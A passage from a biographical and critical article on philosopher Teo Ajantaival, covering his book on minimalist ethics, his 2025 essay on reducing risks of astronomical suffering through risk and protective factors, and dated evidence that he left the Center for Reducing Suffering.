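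In the preface, Ajantaival warns that the book "is not for everyone" and says it presents no new theory. He wants to introduce and defend minimalist views in general, including some he doesn't hold. His own view is consequentialist, concerned only with wellbeing, and focused on experience, and it gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering. That priority helps him resist trading agony for mild discomfort. Because of the rest of his view, he is among the minimalists most exposed to the empty-world objection and can't himself use most of the answers in the essay on absurd acts.

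A reader suggested "minimizing" as a clearer word than "minimalist". Ajantaival replied in *New Book* that it might sound too closely tied to consequentialism and optimising. He wanted a word that would also suit a minimalist who cared mainly about virtue or relationships. He had also played down his old argument from a single measure of value. He still found it a major reason to favour minimalism, but he hadn't yet set it out in enough detail and thought it might work better separately. He added that many of the book's points apply equally to people who recognise several independent bads.

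The announcement carried two endorsements. Clark Wolf, a philosophy professor at Iowa State University, called the book "important, original, and tremendously valuable", and thought that even readers with reservations about thoroughgoing minimalism would benefit from it. Jonathan Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, welcomed its challenge to the idea that enough bliss can always compensate for extreme suffering. Both were likely to be sympathetic, given Leighton's role and Wolf's earlier papers, which Ajantaival cites as defences of essentially minimalist views.

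Dawes, who was not a specialist, found the book concise, technical and sometimes challenging, and said he really appreciated it. He valued Ajantaival's willingness to accept awkward conclusions, including the one about the empty world, and to push back where Dawes thought prominent effective altruists had misrepresented such views. No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book.

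## The essay on s-risks and the end of the CRS position, 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Ajantaival advised humanity to prioritise avoiding the worst futures over expanding into space. In March 2025, eight months after the book came out, he returned to the practical side of that advice in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025), which considers how people can work steadily on such a remote and unpleasant problem. The essay doesn't depend on minimalism, and he wrote it partly for readers who think happiness can make up for a good deal of suffering.

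Ajantaival sorts s-risks, the risks of vastly more suffering than ever before, into three classes based on the work of his colleague Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*:

- **Incidental s-risks** are side effects of something people want for other reasons. If settlers took factory farms to other planets for the sake of cheap meat, the animals' suffering would be incidental.
- **Agential s-risks** arise when someone causes suffering on purpose, as a sadistic ruler with advanced technology for torture might do.
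- **Natural s-risks** arise without any moral agent's involvement. For example, wild animals might suffer in huge numbers on planets that nobody has visited.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) also worries about a worldwide dictatorship that uses surveillance to stay in power for generations, and about people forcing artificial minds to work, if such minds can suffer. Ajantaival gives no probability for any scenario. He wants protection that also works against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

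### Why people with different ethics can share the aim

Ajantaival argues that people can have reasons to reduce s-risks without holding suffering-focused views, since consequentialists, virtue ethicists and believers in strict moral duties all have reasons to prevent a vast disaster with many very badly off victims. He compares preventing human extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some of the outcomes are terrible, and reducing s-risks to improving the tickets people already hold. He takes the lottery image from a 2024 animated film by Rational Animations.

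An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this agreement. Suppose the future has a 90 percent chance of going well, which is worth +100 and involves no suffering, and a 10 percent chance of going terribly, which is worth −1,000. Someone who adds up good and bad values this future at 90 − 100 = −10. If the chance of disaster falls to 5 percent, the value rises to 95 − 50 = +45. A minimalist ignores the +100, so for them the value rises from −100 to −50. Both welcome the change, but they still disagree about taking another such gamble at the better odds, which the first person values at +45 and the minimalist at −50.

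Ajantaival admits that such tensions exist. He also limits his claim to efforts that don't aim at extinction. He needs this limit because ending humanity would remove many s-risks too, and people who value humanity's future could never support that.

He says that virtually all views can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable if all else is equal. In 2021 he had warned readers that this phrase can hide a lot, and here it leaves out what people would have to give up to reduce s-risks. A person could accept everything in the essay and still give all their money to preventing pandemics. The agreement is still useful, because such a person has no reason to oppose work on s-risks and might choose a version of their own project that also reduces these risks.

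### Keeping many risk factors low

Much of the common ground comes from risk factors, a concept from medicine that Baumann applied to s-risks in 2019 and Ajantaival adopts. Poor diet and lack of exercise make many diseases more likely, so a doctor can give useful advice without predicting which one a patient will get. Similarly, political fanaticism could contribute to many disasters, including some that aren't s-risks.

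Baumann had also described how risk factors make one another worse. Polarisation and conflict can help a cruel person take power. Such a dictator would probably obstruct efforts to prevent s-risks, and advanced technology could multiply the harm. Good conditions in one area can limit the damage from another. Without advanced technology or settlements in space, even the cruellest dictator could harm only beings on Earth.

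The strategy, which Vinding calls bounding, comes from his *Reasoned Politics* (2022). It aims to keep society at a safe distance from a wide range of worst cases without needing to know exactly where each one lies. Ajantaival concludes that keeping all the main risk factors fairly low is better than trying to eliminate any one of them.

This doesn't follow from the interactions alone. Suppose three risk factors each have a value of 4 and the overall risk is their product, 64. Taking one point off each leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, while taking three points off a single factor leaves 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. If every point takes the same effort to remove, concentrating on one factor reduces the overall risk more.

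Spreading the effort works better if each further point on the same factor is harder to remove. If the first point takes 1 unit of effort and the second takes 2, then 3 units can take one point off each factor, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or two points off one factor, which leaves 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. It is plausible that points get harder to remove, since no society is likely to eliminate sadism entirely. Ajantaival uses similar reasoning later in the essay, when he advises people to make the easy improvements in many areas of their lives. Uncertainty about which factors matter most is another good reason to spread the effort.

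### Turning the aim into protective factors

Even people who accept the aim of reducing s-risks may find it hard to keep working on it. Ajantaival compares it with goals that motivate people more naturally, such as helping a friend or finishing a task. Reducing s-risks is abstract, emotionally distant and never finished, and a person can influence the result only indirectly. It is also preventive, so someone who does everything right may have nothing to show for it, while a mistake could do great harm. It is hard to measure or even to break down into next steps. Although Ajantaival is a psychologist, he cites no studies for this comparison and relies on readers recognising the struggle in themselves.

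His remedy is to work on proxies, more manageable goals that stand in for the real one. This idea, too, comes from *Reasoned Politics*, where Vinding argues that a policy's effect on future suffering is hard to measure directly, so it is better to look at factors that are easier to estimate. Ajantaival puts more weight on motivation. He suggests turning each risk factor into its opposite, a protective factor that people can build up. Ideally, the protective factor would be more motivating than the original goal, attract people with other priorities and make progress easier to measure.

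| Risk factor | Protective factor Ajantaival proposes |
|---|---|
| Narrow moral concern, such as neglect of animals or future generations | The best possible breadth of moral concern |
| No coordinated response to harmful social trends | Coordinated efforts against those trends |
| Strong incentives to ignore harm | Corrections to those incentives |
| Sadism and vengefulness, especially among the powerful | Efforts to counter both |
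| Polarisation, fanaticism and escalating conflict | Steps away from fanaticism and escalation |
| Technology that makes suffering worse or more widespread | Cooperative norms for new technology |
| No direct counterpart | Institutions that are better at finding out what is true |

To address s-risks more directly, he also recommends building a healthy movement of people who want to prevent them, promoting cooperation and concern for suffering, guarding against malevolent people in power, and working on worst-case AI safety. This last measure means making AI systems less likely to cause extreme suffering even when things go badly wrong, for instance during an escalating conflict. Ajantaival says these ideas have substantial support among people who work on s-risks, but that there is no consensus on which are best.

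The proposal is more convincing about cooperation than about measurement. He calls measurability perhaps the most fundamental reason to use proxies, but he doesn't propose a measure for any of these factors. It's hard to see how anyone would score the breadth of a society's moral concern, let alone tell when it had reached the best level. Some of the factors are positive mainly in their wording. Countering sadism, for example, is still preventive work, and someone who does it well may have no visible results.

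Sharing goals with others also has a drawback. If many people already have good reasons to reduce polarisation, a handful of researchers worried about s-risks may add little. They might achieve more by working on a narrower problem that nobody else is working on, even if it attracts fewer allies.

### Personal factors and Vinding's unpublished book

The rest of the advice concerns the people doing the work. Ajantaival lists 13 areas of personal development, including sleep, exercise, compassion, a sense of purpose and awareness of one's own desire for status. He suggests thinking of learning and good habits as stored potential to prevent suffering later, much as a raised weight stores energy. In this view, someone patiently building skills is already making progress, even if they have not yet prevented any suffering. This develops his 2021 argument that rest and enjoyment help people keep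 going.

For 12 of the 13 areas, he refers readers to Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, which was still unpublished. For the other, advice on obsession with one's own impact, he cites an essay by David Althaus and Ewelina Tur. He must have had access to an early version of Vinding's book, because he cites it by section number, and in November 2025 CRS still described its first draft as recently finished.

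*Reducing extreme suffering in healthy ways* (Vinding, 2025), a chapter of Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*, also recommends replacing the negative goal of reducing suffering with constructive ones, such as gaining knowledge and resources. Ajantaival credits the book for this point. The finished book came out in 2026, and Vinding presents it as a combination of ethics and self-help.

Baumann, Vinding and Simon Knutsson commented on a draft of Ajantaival's essay. Most of its parts come from Baumann or Vinding, as Ajantaival acknowledges in his notes. His main contribution was to connect their work on risks and policy with the question of what keeps people motivated.

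### Uncertain effects and misleading proxies

Ajantaival admits that people may be unable to tell whether their actions will reduce or increase s-risks. He warns against acting too early, because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does. He adds that even widening moral concern carries risks, and refers readers to Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* for more on them.

He offers two replies. The first, from Vinding, is that people can be very unsure about outcomes without being equally unsure about strategies. A chess player can't foresee the final position but still knows that developing the pieces early usually helps. The comparison has a serious weakness, because chess players learned this from many finished games, while nobody has seen how even one long-term future turns out. Ajantaival himself lists delayed feedback among the reasons the goal is hard to pursue.

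The second reply comes from Anthony DiGiovanni, whose 2023 guide to s-risks recommends looking for near-term events, such as the start of a permanent dictatorship, that could lock in the conditions for enormous suffering later. This approach is more promising because it requires forecasting decades ahead instead of millions of years, but people must still recognise which lasting conditions are dangerous.

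Ajantaival also recommends relying on widely respected virtues when the effects of an action are unclear, on the grounds that they generally lead to better outcomes. That is a claim about effects, so a thorough sceptic could doubt it too. Vinding's later essay *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* avoids this problem by arguing that virtues can guide people even if consequences give them no guidance at all. However, people in that position can no longer be confident that virtue will reduce s-risks.

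People may pursue proxies at the expense of the real goal. For instance, a group that measured its movement by the number of members might drop its least popular concerns to attract more people. Ajantaival advises readers to remember that every proxy is imperfect and to keep looking for better ones. His advice is sound but general, and he doesn't explain how a group would notice that it had gone wrong. The risk may be greatest for the proxies he likes best, because a proxy that is enjoyable, popular and easy to measure is also easy to pursue for its own sake.

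The essay got little public discussion. The forum version's only comment was an automatic summary posted by the forum's own team.

### The end of the CRS position

The evidence that Ajantaival left CRS comes from a few dated web pages. A copy of the CRS team page stored on 17 November 2025 still describes him as working on research projects there. Four days later, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) published an appeal for the Effective Altruism Forum's Marginal Funding Week. The appeal names three existing staff members, Vinding, Baumann and Alistair Webster, who had managed communications, and four people who had recently joined them, Ada Sevimli, Alistair Stewart, David Veldran and Zoé Roy-Stang. It mentions Ajantaival only as the author of one of the year's essays.

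The appeal is probably better evidence than the team page, which was out of date and mentioned none of the four newcomers. Ajantaival had therefore most likely left the regular staff by 21 November 2025. He may still have had a looser connection with CRS, since the appeal also omits Knutsson, who worked part-time on texts for the CRS website.

Later pages also suggest that Ajantaival had left the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). By May 2026 his forum profile began "Worked on suffering-focused ethics", while an earlier version began with "Working". The CRS *Team* page no longer listed him in July 2026. A September 2026 copy of the introduction to his essay series still calls him a "CRS researcher", but this text had probably not been updated. Neither he nor CRS appears to have announced his departure or given a reason for it.

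CRS was growing when his name disappeared from its team page. Its yearly budget had usually been about $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. Its seven staff members worked the equivalent of about five full-time positions, and one of the founders needed no regular salary. The growth had ended by July 2026, when Sevimli was also missing from the team page and Webster had become a consultant.

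By December 2026, CRS had the equivalent of about three full-time staff, according to its *Essay contest* page. It was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers on AI or space governance. They would look for practical ways to reduce s-risks, whereas Ajantaival had worked mostly on theories of value.

He appears to have published no essays on ethics since March 2025, but he still comments on the forum. One recent comment seems to answer *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, a post about a deep calm that its author reached through meditation. The author preferred this calm to bliss and felt no urge to spread it everywhere, but thought that bliss does create such an urge. Ajantaival wrote that he also found equanimity preferable to chasing bliss, but that even bliss didn't make him want to spread it everywhere.
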